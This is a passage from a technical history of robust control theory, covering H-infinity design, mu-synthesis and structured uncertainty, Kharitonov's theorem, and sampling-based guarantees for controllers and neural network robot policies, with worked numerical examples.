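The equations also describe a game. The controller chooses u and an imaginary opponent chooses w. The controller tries to minimize, and the opponent to maximize,

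∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt

The opponent's score rises with the size of z and falls by γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. If the norm of the closed loop is below γ and the plant starts at rest, no disturbance gives the opponent a positive score. When the state is known, the opponent's best strategy is w = B₁ᵀXx/γ². For the cart with γ = 1.25, this is a push of 1.07x away from the target, which cancels almost two thirds of the controller's correction.

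When measurements are noisy, the controller contains a filter that resembles a Kalman filter. A Kalman filter predicts the next state assuming the disturbance averages zero. The H-infinity filter includes the worst-case disturbance in its prediction, and its gain depends on both X and Y. Doyle, Glover and colleagues interpret it as the optimal filter for estimating the command when that disturbance acts on the plant.

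Designing for the worst-case signal is pessimistic for ordinary disturbances such as wind, which does not adapt to the controller's weakest frequency. It makes more sense for model error, because the output of an unmodeled component depends on the signals in the loop and can repeatedly push the system at the worst moment. A controller that can withstand every signal of a given energy can also withstand every component that could produce one. Doyle wrote that robust stability was the main motivation for H-infinity methods, and that for disturbances "we compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything".

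Parts of the game theory were older. Safonov and Fan point to a 1967 paper by Medanic that used games to design controllers for uncertain plants, and to a 1977 theory by Mageirou and Ho that others rediscovered ten years later. The H-infinity equations are also closely related to those of risk-sensitive control.

### H-infinity loop-shaping

Choosing weights for every signal takes practice. H-infinity loop-shaping, which Duncan McFarlane and Keith Glover set out in a 1989 book, starts with the more familiar task of shaping the loop gain. The engineer adds simple filters to the plant to make this gain high at low frequencies, for accuracy, and low at high frequencies, where the model is poor. An H-infinity calculation then adjusts the controller to make the shaped loop as tolerant of model error as possible. Most of the adjustment is near the frequency where the loop gain passes 1, because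 phase matters most there.

The calculation defines its ball differently, writing the shaped plant as a ratio N/M of two stable transfer functions and allowing errors in both. The integrator 1/s, for example, is 1/(s + 1) divided by s/(s + 1). Subtracting 0.1/(s + 1) from the denominator turns it into 1/(s − 0.1), an unstable plant. The error has a norm of only 0.1, but no multiplicative ball around 1/s contains the new plant because the required Δ would be unstable. A controller gain of 1 stabilizes every plant whose combined error in N and M has a norm below 0.707.

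Without a controller, one of the two plants stays where it is and the other drifts away exponentially, but with a gain of 1 they behave almost alike. In 1980 Zames and his student Ahmed El-Sakkary proposed the gap metric, a distance between plants that treats such pairs as close. *The Legacy of George Zames* traces the metric to the question of which model errors a closed loop can tolerate without becoming unstable, rather than to a particular description of the error.

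### Limits that apply to every linear controller

Some tradeoffs apply to every linear controller, however well optimized, including one found by reinforcement learning. They also apply to smooth nonlinear policies for small motions around an equilibrium, where the policies behave almost linearly.

Good disturbance rejection requires a small S, and tolerance of multiplicative error requires a small T. Since S + T = 1, they cannot both be below 1/2 in size at the same frequency. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum show that, with weights W₁ on S and W₂ on T, a controller can meet the performance target for every plant in the ball only if at least one of the weights is below 1 at each frequency. No controller can therefore guarantee precise tracking at frequencies where the model may be completely wrong.

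Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, found a limit on S across frequencies in 1945. In its later, more general form it reads

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

The integral runs over all positive frequencies, and the pᵢ are the unstable poles of L, the rates at which its unstable modes grow. The formula applies if L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If L has no unstable poles, the right side is zero, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others.

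Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold from 0 to 10 radians per second, which contributes 10 × ln(1/10), or about −23, to the integral. If unmodeled dynamics force the loop gain to be negligible above 50 radians per second, the range from 10 to 50 must contribute about +23 to compensate. Disturbances somewhere in that range must then grow by a factor of at least 1.78. If the plant also has an unstable pole at 10, the right side of the formula is 31.4 and the factor rises to 3.9. The smallest distance between L(jω) and the point −1 is 1 divided by the peak of |S|, so this loop comes within 0.26 of that point.

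Bode's formula also shows why the LQR guarantee cannot hold in a real machine. Kalman's inequality, |1 + L| ≥ 1, means that |S| never exceeds 1. This is possible because the L of an ideal LQR loop falls only as fast as 1/ω. One more lag in the actuator makes L fall as 1/ω², and then |S| must exceed 1 at some frequency.

Controlling an unstable plant requires a minimum level of model accuracy. At an unstable pole p, every stabilizing controller has T(p) = 1, so ‖WT‖∞ is at least |W(p)|. If |W(p)| is 1 or more, no controller can stabilize every plant in the ball. Roughly speaking, the model's error must be below 100 percent at the frequency p, so faster instabilities require models that stay accurate at higher frequencies.

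Balancing a stick on the hand illustrates this. For a light stick with its mass at the top, p is about √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length, so p is 3.1 per second for a one-meter stick and 9.9 for a ten-centimeter one. With the weight 0.1s, which covers an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds, |W(p)| is 0.31 for the long stick and 0.99 for the short one, which leaves almost no room for any other error with the short stick.

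Balancing the stick can be much harder for a person who watches only its bottom end, as Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum explain. To carry a balanced stick to the right, the hand has to move left first so that the stick tips to the right. The transfer function from the applied force to the position of the hand is zero at s = z, where z = √(g/l). This zero multiplies the lower bound on ‖WT‖∞ by (p + z)/(p − z), which is very large when p and z are close. In their model of a pendulum on a cart, with a pendulum mass one tenth of the cart's, the factor is 42. The model would then have to be accurate to about 2.4 percent near the frequency p, even for a long stick. Measuring the position of the top instead removes both the zero and this factor.

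## 1982 to 1994: Structured uncertainty and mu-synthesis

H-infinity control in its basic form gathers all model error into one block Δ and limits only its size. Engineers usually also know where each error enters the equations and which errors are unrelated, such as those in an aircraft's actuator and its wing's lift. A test that ignores this information protects against combinations of errors that cannot occur. In the 1980s, control theorists developed a measure called mu, or the structured singular value, that takes the location of each error into account.

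### Pulling out the uncertain parts

Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, use the example of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with a damper c. Suppose the engineer knows each value to within 20 percent:

m = m₀(1 + 0.2δ₁), c = c₀(1 + 0.2δ₂), k = k₀(1 + 0.2δ₃)

Here m₀, c₀ and k₀ are the nominal values, and each δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. An outside force F produces acceleration a, speed v and displacement x according to F = ma + cv + kx. Substituting the uncertain values gives

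m₀a + c₀v + k₀x = F − 0.2(δ₁m₀a + δ₂c₀v + δ₃k₀x)

Without the bracket, this is the nominal model. The bracket describes three small feedback loops. Each loop multiplies one signal from the nominal model by an unknown number δ and returns the result as an extra force.

Control engineers call this step "pulling out" the uncertainties. They put everything known into one system M and the unknown parts into a matrix Δ with δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros represent known facts, for instance that an error in the damper cannot produce a force that depends on displacement. Unmodeled dynamics become further blocks on the diagonal, each with its own frequency-dependent weight. Connecting several components with such errors again gives a known system with a block-diagonal Δ.

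According to Safonov and Fan, Michael Safonov formulated the problem this way in his 1977 doctoral thesis, and in 1980 he gave the resulting stability margin the symbol k_m. Doyle introduced its reciprocal in 1982 and called it mu.

### The definition of mu

Let M be the response of the known system at one frequency. A signal u enters Δ, leaves as v = Δu, and returns as u = Mv. If the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, some nonzero signal can sustain itself in this loop, which puts the loop on the edge of instability.

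The size of Δ is its largest singular value σ(Δ), the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a block-diagonal matrix, this is the size of the largest block. Mu is then

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0}

or zero if no Δ with that structure makes the determinant zero. Suppose the nominal loop is stable and the engineer has scaled the weights so that no block is larger than 1. The loop is then stable for every allowed Δ exactly when μ(M) is below 1 at every frequency. If the highest value is 0.8, the loop tolerates errors up to 1.25 times as large as those in the set.

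If Δ is one full block with no zeros, mu equals σ(M) and the test is the same as the H-infinity test. With more structure, the two can be far apart. Take the matrix

M = [0, 10; 0.1, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its largest singular value is 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1. If the errors are two independent perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is

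det(I − MΔ) = 1 − (10δ₂)(0.1δ₁) = 1 − δ₁δ₂

This can be zero only if at least one perturbation has a size of 1 or more. Mu is therefore 1, and the single-ball test understates the tolerable error by a factor of 10. With entries of 1,000 and 0.001, the factor would be 1,000. Doyle (1985) points out in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* that the single-ball test can be arbitrarily conservative.

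The test fails because the ball contains a Δ with 0.1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. This matrix carries a signal from the input of one uncertain component to the output of the other. If the components are a rudder actuator and an engine, the aircraft has no such path.

### Diagonal scaling

The definition of mu does not provide a practical way to compute it, because searching directly for the smallest destabilizing Δ can get stuck. But the small-gain test gives better answers after a change of units. Suppose we measure the signals at the first component in units that multiply their values by d. With D = diag(d, 1), the matrix M becomes

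DMD⁻¹ = [0, 10d; 0.1/d, 0]

The largest singular value of the rescaled matrix is the larger of 10d and 0.1/d. At d = 0.1 both equal 1, which is the correct value of mu. The change of units leaves a diagonal Δ unchanged, since DΔD⁻¹ = Δ, so the same errors destabilize the loop.

In general, the smallest σ(DMD⁻¹) over all scalings D is an upper bound on mu. A computer can find this minimum reliably because the problem is convex, which means a downhill search cannot end in a false minimum. Doyle proved in 1982 that the bound is exact for up to three separate complex blocks. With four blocks it can be too high, and Packard and Doyle give a matrix for which the bound is 1 and mu is about 0.873. In 1985 Doyle reported that extensive computation had found no problem with complex blocks in which the upper and lower bounds differed by more than about 15 percent.

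The lower bound comes from searching for a Δ that destabilizes the loop. The search can miss the smallest such Δ, but any Δ it finds gives a specific plant that the controller fails to stabilize. An upper bound below 1 proves robust stability, and a lower bound above 1 disproves it. If 1 lies between the bounds, tighter bounds are needed to decide.

### Performance as a fictitious uncertainty

A controller that keeps every plant in the set stable usually must also reject disturbances well for every one of them, a property called robust performance. *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (Doyle, Wall and Stein, 1982) introduced mu as a way to measure this property.

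Their method adds a fictitious uncertain block that connects the weighted error back to the disturbance. Because the small-gain test is exact for a single full block, the gain from disturbance to error is below 1 exactly when no fictitious block of size 1 or less can destabilize the loop. This holds for every plant in the set exactly when the loop is stable for every combination of model error and fictitious block. One mu test on the enlarged Δ, which contains both, therefore covers stability and performance.

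With one multiplicative error and one performance requirement, mu has a simple formula:

μ = |W₁S| + |W₂T|

As before, W₁ is the performance weight on S and W₂ is the error weight on T. We can apply this to the cart with plant 1/s, controller gain c and an unknown delay of up to 0.05 seconds, for which the robust stability test allowed any c below 20. Suppose that feedback must also never more than double a disturbance, so W₁ = 0.5. The formula gives

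μ = (0.5 + 0.05c) · ω/√(ω² + c²)

which approaches 0.5 + 0.05c at high frequencies. The requirement therefore holds for every plant in the ball only up to c = 10.

A gain of 15 passes when we check the two goals separately. The nominal cart never amplifies a disturbance, and the stability test gives 0.75. But mu reaches 1.25, and some plants in the ball amplify some disturbances almost fourfold. With a pure delay of 0.05 seconds, the cart amplifies some disturbances by a factor of about 2.1, so the requirement also fails, though narrowly, for the error the engineer had in mind.

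### D-K iteration

Mu-synthesis is the search for a controller K that makes mu small. Since mu itself is hard to compute, engineers minimize its upper bound over both K and D. Doyle described a method, now called D-K iteration, that alternates between them:

1. Set D to the identity and compute an H-infinity controller K.
2. Keep K fixed. At each of many frequencies, find the D that gives the lowest upper bound.
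3. Fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to each scaling. Only the magnitudes matter, because the phase of D does not affect the norm.
4. Build D and D⁻¹ into the plant model, compute a new H-infinity controller and return to step 2.

The engineer stops when the highest value is below 1 or no longer falls. Only fitting errors in step 3 can make the bound worse. If the bound ends below 1, the controller meets its specification on every plant in the set.

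However, the method may not find the best controller. The problem is convex in D with K fixed, and convex in K (suitably rewritten) with D fixed, but not in both together. A small example of the kind that Doyle used shows the consequence. Let a single number q stand for the controller, and let

M = [1, 1; q, −1]

The best choice is q = 0, which gives mu = 1. With D = diag(d, 1), the upper bound is lowest at q = d² for a fixed d, and at d = √q for a fixed q. If we start from q = d = 1, neither step changes anything, and the bound stays at 1.41. If we start from d = 0.5, the iteration moves to q = 0.25 and the bound stays at 1.12.

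Doyle suggested computing the best D before choosing the controller, and wrote that this search was convex in the constant-matrix case. A later three-block example by Packard and Doyle shows that it is not convex in general. In that example, the scalings that allow a good controller form two separate regions, so a search that starts near one can miss the other. An engineer whose iteration stops at 1.2 therefore cannot tell whether the specification is impossible to meet or the search missed a better scaling.

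The controllers also tend to have many states, because D-K iteration adds the states of the scalings to those of the plant and weights. Suppose the plant and weights have 10 states, there are three blocks with one signal each, and each scaling needs a fourth-order transfer function. Only the ratios between scalings matter, so one can stay at 1. The other two enter as both D and D⁻¹, which adds 16 states and produces a controller with 26. Engineers usually remove the states that matter least and then compute mu again for the reduced controller.

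### Real parameters

The scaling method treats each δ as a complex number, which can change a signal's phase as well as its size. This suits unmodeled dynamics but not a mass or a stiffness. For the mass on the spring with m₀ = k₀ = 1, a light damper (c₀ = 0.1) and no controller, the table shows how large an error in each of the three parameters the system tolerates under each description.

| Description of the error | Guaranteed stable for errors below |
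|---|---|
| One full complex block | 4.1% |
| Three separate complex numbers | 4.8% |
| Three separate real numbers | 100% |

The last row is correct, because a mass with a positive spring and a positive damper always comes to rest. A complex δ₃ represents a spring whose force can lag behind its displacement. Such a spring adds energy to the motion in every cycle, and even a little added energy is enough to make a lightly damped system unstable. Separating the three errors hardly reduces the conservatism, because almost all of it comes from allowing this phase shift.

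Mu has the same definition when some blocks must be real, but it is much harder to compute. Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, proved that deciding whether mu reaches a given value is NP-hard if the uncertainty is real or a mixture of real and complex. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size. The proof converts a problem already known to be hard, maximizing a quadratic function of variables that each lie in an interval, into a mu problem. Each variable becomes a real uncertain parameter and the function becomes a performance requirement, so a fast method for computing mu would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

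Toker and Özbay (1998), in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems*, showed that the purely complex case is NP-hard too, for both analysis and synthesis. Complex mu is easier to approximate, though. Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, notes that its scaling bound is too high by at most a factor proportional to the size of the problem. For real mu, he proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within any factor, even one that grows exponentially with problem size, unless P = NP.

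Real mu can also jump when the entries of M change slightly. Packard and Doyle consider this a serious objection to using real mu as a measure of robustness, since M comes from an inexact model. Under mild conditions, adding a block of complex uncertainty removes the jumps, and a realistic uncertainty set normally includes such a block anyway to cover unmodeled dynamics. Computing mu is still NP-hard with the complex block included.

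These results concern the worst cases, and typical engineering problems are often easier. Programs compute upper and lower bounds on mu. If the gap is too wide, they divide the parameter ranges into smaller boxes and bound mu on each. ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory, found in benchmarks that the best current lower-bound algorithms are very accurate and fast. Other researchers avoided the hardness by testing controllers on random samples of plants, which gives a probabilistic answer.

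### Kharitonov's theorem

A separate line of research dealt only with real parameters. The stability of a linear loop depends on the roots of its characteristic polynomial,

a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + … + aₙsⁿ

and the loop is stable if every root has a negative real part. Suppose each coefficient can lie anywhere between a lowest and a highest value, independently of the others. With 10 uncertain coefficients there are 1,024 combinations of extreme values, and infinitely many in between. Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that it is enough to check four polynomials. Starting from a₀, their coefficients follow these repeating patterns:

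- low, low, high, high
- high, high, low, low
- low, high, high, low
- high, low, low, high

For example, Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, describes an unstable plant b/(s − a), with a between 0.8 and 1.1 and b between 1.7 and 2.6. Its actuator has the nominal response 10/(s + 10) and its controller is 3 + 4.5/s. With a perfect actuator model, the characteristic polynomial is

s³ + (10 − a)s² + (30b − 10a)s + 45b

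A cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients is stable if a₂a₁ exceeds a₀. The worst case has the lowest a₂ and a₁, 8.9 and 40, and the highest a₀, 117. Since 8.9 × 40 = 356, which exceeds 117, the loop is stable over the whole range.

The theorem's weakness is that it treats the coefficients as independent, while a physical parameter usually appears in several of them. If b could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10, the same test would compare 8.9 × 4 = 35.6 with 450 and fail, even though the loop is stable for every b in that range. The failing polynomial uses b = 0.5 in one coefficient and b = 10 in another, but b has a single value in any given plant. Packard and Doyle explain that Kharitonov's theorem and related results correspond to a special class of mu problems for which the upper bound is exact, and that problems in which parameters multiply each other generally fall outside this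 class.

### What a mu result guarantees

Seiler's full example also includes an actuator error of up to 0.1 at every frequency, compared with a nominal gain of 1 for slow signals. For every a and b in their ranges, the loop stays stable even if the actuator error is almost five times this limit.

This guarantee assumes that the errors stay constant while the loop runs. Packard and Doyle show that frequency-dependent scalings do not, in general, support any conclusion about parameters that change over time, such as the mass of a rocket burning fuel. A stricter test uses one constant scaling and covers errors that change arbitrarily fast, but it also rejects controllers that would work if the parameters changed slowly or not at all.

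The guarantee also depends on the numbers 0.8, 1.1, 1.7, 2.6 and 0.1, which the engineer has to supply. The uncertainty set contains no plant with a sensor delay of 0.12 seconds, yet that delay makes this loop unstable even if a, b and the actuator are all nominal. Packard and Doyle mention a variant of mu for model validation, which checks whether measured data are consistent with the model and its uncertainty set. This check can show that a set is too small. The engineer still has to judge whether the set covers conditions that nobody has measured, such as a worn gearbox or a colder day.

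## 1990 to 2010: Testing and designing controllers on random samples of plants

Computing mu is hard partly because the answer has to hold for every plant in the set. An engineer who can accept failure on a small share of plants can instead draw plants at random, test the controller on each one, and count the failures. Checking the stability of one known linear plant takes only an eigenvalue calculation, so a computer can test many thousands. Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001) proposed solutions of this kind to several hard problems, including robust stability, in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems*. This is the branch of robust control that most resembles domain randomization, because it also needs a probability distribution over plants.

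### The probability of instability

Robert Stengel of Princeton first applied the idea to the flight control system of the Space Shuttle. *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems* (Stengel and Ryan, 1989) describes the procedure. The engineer gives each uncertain parameter a distribution, then repeatedly draws a value for each and computes the eigenvalues of the closed loop. The share of draws with at least one unstable eigenvalue estimates the probability of instability. The distributions can have any shape, and the parameters can enter the equations in any way.

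Stengel and Ryan estimated the probability of instability for Doyle's LQG counterexample. With the lowest possible controller and filter gains, that loop is stable as long as the plant's input gain is between 0.92 and 1.06 times its assumed value. When they drew the input gain from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09, 48 percent of the loops were unstable. With much higher controller and filter gains and the same standard deviation, 96 percent were unstable. The probability of instability depends on the distribution of the plant's gain as well as on the stability margin.

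Ray and Stengel (1991), in *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems*, compared three LQR controllers for an aircraft with forward-swept wings, which is unstable without control. The first had a low penalty on commands and the second a high one. The third used the second controller's gains multiplied by five. A NASA report of the same title, which Ray published under the name Ryan, gives these estimates of the probability of instability:

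| Assumed errors | Low penalty | High penalty | High penalty, gains × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 30% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Uniform within ±30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, plus varying speed and air density | 7.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| The same, with wings that bend and twist | 4.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The first two rows differ only in the assumed distribution. About a third of Gaussian draws fall outside ±30 percent, and those draws produced all the instability. An engineer who knows only that the parameters are "about 30 percent uncertain" could reasonably choose either distribution. The last row adds dynamics that the first three leave out. With those dynamics included, the third controller, previously the safest of the three, is about as bad as the first. Ryan warns that the samples were too few for definite conclusions about the flexible wings.

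The method also made it possible to compare controllers from rival design schools. In *Robustness of Solutions to a Benchmark Control Problem* (1992), Stengel and Marrison tested ten published controllers for two masses joined by a spring. The controller pushes on the first mass but measures only the position of the second. They ran 20,000 random plants per controller, first with only the spring stiffness uncertain and then with six uncertain parameters, including the masses and the actuator's lag. Four of the ten show the pattern:

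| Controller | Gain margin | Phase margin | Unstable, stiffness uncertain | Unstable, six parameters uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5.7 | 59° | 0 | 5.9% |
| F | 1.8 | 24° | 0 | 22.4% |
| I | 1.7 | 28° | 0 | 2.9% |
| B | 1.5 | 27° | 2.3% | 3.9% |

Controller F had the second-largest gain margin of the ten but was unstable almost six times as often as B. Stengel and Marrison concluded that gain and phase margins do not reliably predict the probability of instability. Changing the spring or mass shifts the frequency at which the plant vibrates, and neither margin accounts for that shift. Controller D, an H-infinity design, had by far the largest margins, but its peak force in response to a unit disturbance was almost 300 units. On every sampled plant, it exceeded the actuator limit of 1 unit that Stengel and Marrison had chosen.

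### How many plants to test

When random sampling is used to estimate a probability of failure, the accuracy of the estimate depends only on the number of draws, however many parameters vary, because each draw either fails or doesn't. Stengel and Ryan's comparison of sampling with a grid is therefore misleading for this purpose. Testing 10 parameters at 10 values each takes 10 billion runs, and they calculated that 10,000 random draws are equivalent to a grid with fewer than three values per parameter. Stengel's later papers calculated confidence intervals by treating each draw as a pass or a failure.

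Let p be the true share of plants on which the controller fails and p̂ the share in a sample of n independent draws. A Chernoff bound, in the form that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

Probability that |p̂ − p| > ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an accuracy of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.001, the engineer needs 38,005 plants. Here ε is the largest allowed error in the estimated share, and δ is the chance of drawing a sample that gives a larger error. If the engineer needs only an upper limit on p, the 2 inside the logarithm disappears and 34,539 plants are enough.

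A different question takes far fewer. Suppose the engineer tests n plants, notes the highest cost, and wants to know how many other plants would exceed it. Let c be the cost that exactly 1 percent of all plants exceed. The highest sampled cost can be below c only if every draw came from the other 99 percent, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. In general,

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

which gives 688 plants for the same ε and δ. With 99.9 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of plants have a higher cost than the worst of the 688. At ε = 0.001 the two formulas give about 3.8 million and 6,905, because the first grows with 1/ε² and the second with roughly 1/ε.

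The second formula doesn't limit how much worse the remaining 1 percent can be. It also applies when the engineer sees no failures. Ryan and Stengel (1990), in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems*, drew 50,000 versions of a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters and found none unstable. With 99.9 percent confidence, the probability of instability is then below 0.014 percent. In 500 simulated movements, however, the arm's response left the range they considered acceptable 18 percent of the time.

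### Minimizing the average

Random sampling can be used to search for the best controller as well as to evaluate a given one. Vidyasagar (2001), in *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory*, argued that the search should optimize average performance over the plants, because optimizing for the worst case usually leads to conservative designs. Domain randomization has essentially the same objective. Fujinami and colleagues note the similarity, but add that Vidyasagar kept the distribution of plants fixed instead of fitting it to data from the real plant.

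The 38,005 plants give an accurate average for one controller chosen before the draw. But an optimizer picks whichever controller does best on the sample, and part of that success may be luck. The accuracy guarantee therefore has to hold for all candidate controllers at once, a property called uniform convergence of empirical means.

With M candidates, dividing δ by M is enough. For 1,000 candidates, the first formula then gives 72,544 plants, less than twice as many as for one. (The costs must lie between 0 and 1, which the engineer can ensure by rescaling them and giving every unstable plant a cost of 1.) But a controller with adjustable gains has infinitely many candidates. For this case, statistical learning theory uses the number of different patterns of passes and failures that the candidates can produce on n plants. If that number grows slowly enough with n, uniform convergence still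 holds.

Vidyasagar showed that it does hold whenever a finite number of polynomial inequalities can express the performance requirement. Stability of a linear loop is one such requirement, as the test a₂a₁ > a₀ for the cubic in Seiler's example illustrates. The result also covers weighted H-infinity design. For these problems Vidyasagar obtained randomized algorithms that run in polynomial time. The exact problems are NP-hard, but the algorithms solve an easier version, in which the answers are only approximate and have a small chance of being wrong.

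### The scenario approach

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi still designed for the worst case, but only over a sample of plants. In their scenario approach, which they set out for control design in 2006, the engineer draws N plants once, calls them scenarios, and finds the controller with the best worst-case performance over them. The question is then how often this controller will perform worse than that on a new plant.

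The chance that a new plant violates a design based on N sampled plants, or scenarios, has a simple bound if the design problem is convex and has a single best solution. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. (In a plane, for example, two straight walls are enough to stop a ball from rolling further downhill.) An extra plant can violate the design only if it would be among the d decisive ones in the enlarged sample of N + 1. Since all the plants come from the same distribution, the chance of this is at most d/(N + 1). With 10 variables and 3,382 scenarios, the average chance of a violation is below 0.3 percent.

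An average over all possible samples doesn't rule out an unlucky one. In 2008 Campi and Simone Garatti proved the exact condition for confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of plants violate the design:

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i plants out of N. The left side is the probability that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N draws. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, which again gives 688. For d = 10 the smallest suitable N is about 2,260. A simpler formula that is always sufficient,

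N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

gives 3,382. Calafiore and Campi's formula from 2006 would have required about 12,000.

In the truck example, the variables are the controller gain k and the cost limit, so d = 2, and the problem is convex in both. The exact condition gives 920 scenarios, which are randomly drawn trips. If one trip in a hundred is empty, the sample almost certainly includes an empty truck, and the design is the worst-case gain, k = 0.5. If only one trip in a thousand is empty, the sample has a 40 percent chance of including no empty truck, in which case the design is k = 1, which makes the empty truck unstable. The guarantee still holds, because this design fails on far fewer than 1 percent of trips.

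Many control problems are not convex as first written. For linear plants with measured states, a standard remedy is to write the gain as K = YP⁻¹ and search over the matrices Y and P, using the same P for all scenarios. The condition that the loop is stable and has an H-infinity norm below γ is then convex in Y, P and γ². With three states and one command, P has six independent entries and Y has three, so the search has 10 variables including γ². Sharing P makes the design more conservative, because the design also protects against plants that switch between scenarios while running.

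### What the sample cannot contain

All these results assume independent draws from the distribution that produces the real plants. If the engineer samples from the wrong distribution, more samples make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error this causes.

Correlations between parameters are easy to miss. Suppose a controller fails only when 10 parameters are all in the top fifth of their ranges. If the parameters are independent, this happens about once in 10 million draws, and a sample of 38,005 plants will almost certainly miss it. But if cold weather raises friction, stiffness and delay together, the combination may occur every winter. A mu test over the same ranges would reject this controller however rare the combination is. Probabilistic methods are less conservative because they account for rarity, but they are also less safe if the engineer has treated related parameters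 as independent.

### From sampled plants to neural networks

Neither design guarantee is useful for a neural network policy. Training a network is a nonconvex problem, so the argument about d decisive scenarios fails. Every scenario in the sample may affect the result, and the training algorithm may not find the best solution.

Uniform convergence doesn't require convexity, but it requires an enormous sample. A small policy with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 3.2 million possible settings. This number is finite, so the formula for M candidates applies, and it gives about 11 billion plants for an accuracy of 0.01. Trained policies often do well on new plants after training on far fewer. The formula is too pessimistic to certify a trained policy because it covers every policy the weights could represent, including ones that no training algorithm would produce.

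Testing a finished policy avoids the problem. Once the engineer freezes the weights and draws fresh plants, there is only one candidate and each test produces one number. The 688 and 38,005 plants are therefore enough whether the policy has three gains or a billion weights. Rocket makers use the same logic when they simulate thousands of randomized flights before a launch.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) developed such tests for robots in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. Their bounds use only the costs of independent rollouts, where a rollout is one complete run of the policy. If k of n rollouts fail, the upper limit on the failure probability, with confidence 1 − δ, is the largest q for which k or fewer failures would have a probability of at least δ. For example, five failures in 2,000 rollouts is an observed rate of 0.25 percent, and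 the upper limit is about 0.8 percent with 99.9 percent confidence.

Vincent and colleagues also bound the cost that a chosen share of rollouts stays below, using a statistical result from 1945 that includes the 688 rule as a special case. To bound the mean cost, or the mean of the worst few percent, the engineer must know a maximum possible cost. Without one, a very rare, very high-cost accident could raise the mean by any amount without appearing in the sample. They checked the bounds on simulated running, walking and swimming robots. They computed each bound from 100 rollouts, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed.

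The test loses its guarantee if the engineer uses it to choose a policy. Vincent and colleagues show this with a simulated robot hand that handles an egg of uncertain mass and friction. A policy can have the best bound partly because its rollouts were lucky, so the bounds need a correction for the number of candidates. For 10 policies, dividing δ by 10 raises the number of rollouts needed per policy from 688 to 917. The same applies when an engineer saves many versions of a network during training and keeps the one with the best test score.

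Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the real robot's random behavior exactly. They acknowledge that this is never quite true, so they also derive bounds that allow for a specified difference between the two. If the real robot fails at most 2 percentage points more often than the simulated one, a 1 percent limit on the simulated failure rate becomes a 3 percent limit on the real one. The engineer has to supply the 2-point figure, which no number of simulated rollouts can provide. The figure is again an explicit bound on model error, but it applies to the failure rate rather than the plant's dynamics.

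Rollouts on the physical robot would remove the need for an accurate simulator, and the same formulas would apply. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent would take 688 rollouts without a failure, or 57 hours at five minutes each. The result would hold only for that robot and the test conditions.

### Fixed scenarios and redrawn plants

The scenario approach draws its plants once, while domain randomization usually draws new ones for every training episode. Nguyen-Le and Matni compared fixed and redrawn plants on a pole balanced on a cart, with a pole length between 0.2 and 0.8 meters. Both versions minimized the average LQR cost with eight plants in memory at a time. One kept the same eight throughout, and the other drew eight new ones at each of 10,000 steps. Over 1,000 repetitions, redrawing produced controllers with a lower average cost and less variation between repetitions. Redrawing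 took 40.5 seconds per controller, compared with 33.1 seconds for fixed plants.

The reason is that eight fixed lengths may happen to include too many short poles, and further optimization can't correct this. With redrawing, the controller is optimized on 80,000 plants over the whole run, so the variation between draws mostly averages out. The difference would be smaller with thousands of fixed plants. The experiment does not test the scenario approach, since both versions minimized the average cost instead of the worst cost.

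Redrawing plants during training works well for minimizing an average, but it doesn't suit a worst-case guarantee. The scenario proof requires a single list of plants on which the final controller always stays within the cost limit. Redrawing doesn't provide such a list, because later updates can worsen the policy's performance on plants from earlier episodes. If the policy has almost stopped changing, the average reward over the last episodes approximates the result of testing the final policy on new plants. For a formal bound, the engineer still has to stop training and test the policy on newly drawn plants.

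## 1990s to 2026: Industrial use of H-infinity, PID and gain scheduling

Most controllers running in factories and aircraft use PID control, a formula with three adjustable numbers that was already common in the 1940s. Few were designed with the methods of the last three sections. Engineers used H-infinity control and mu-synthesis in satellites, rockets and hard disks, but these remained specialist tools until about 2010, when engineers got software that could apply H-infinity methods to the simple controllers they already used.

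### PID control

A PID controller computes its command from the error e, the desired value minus the measured one:

u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt

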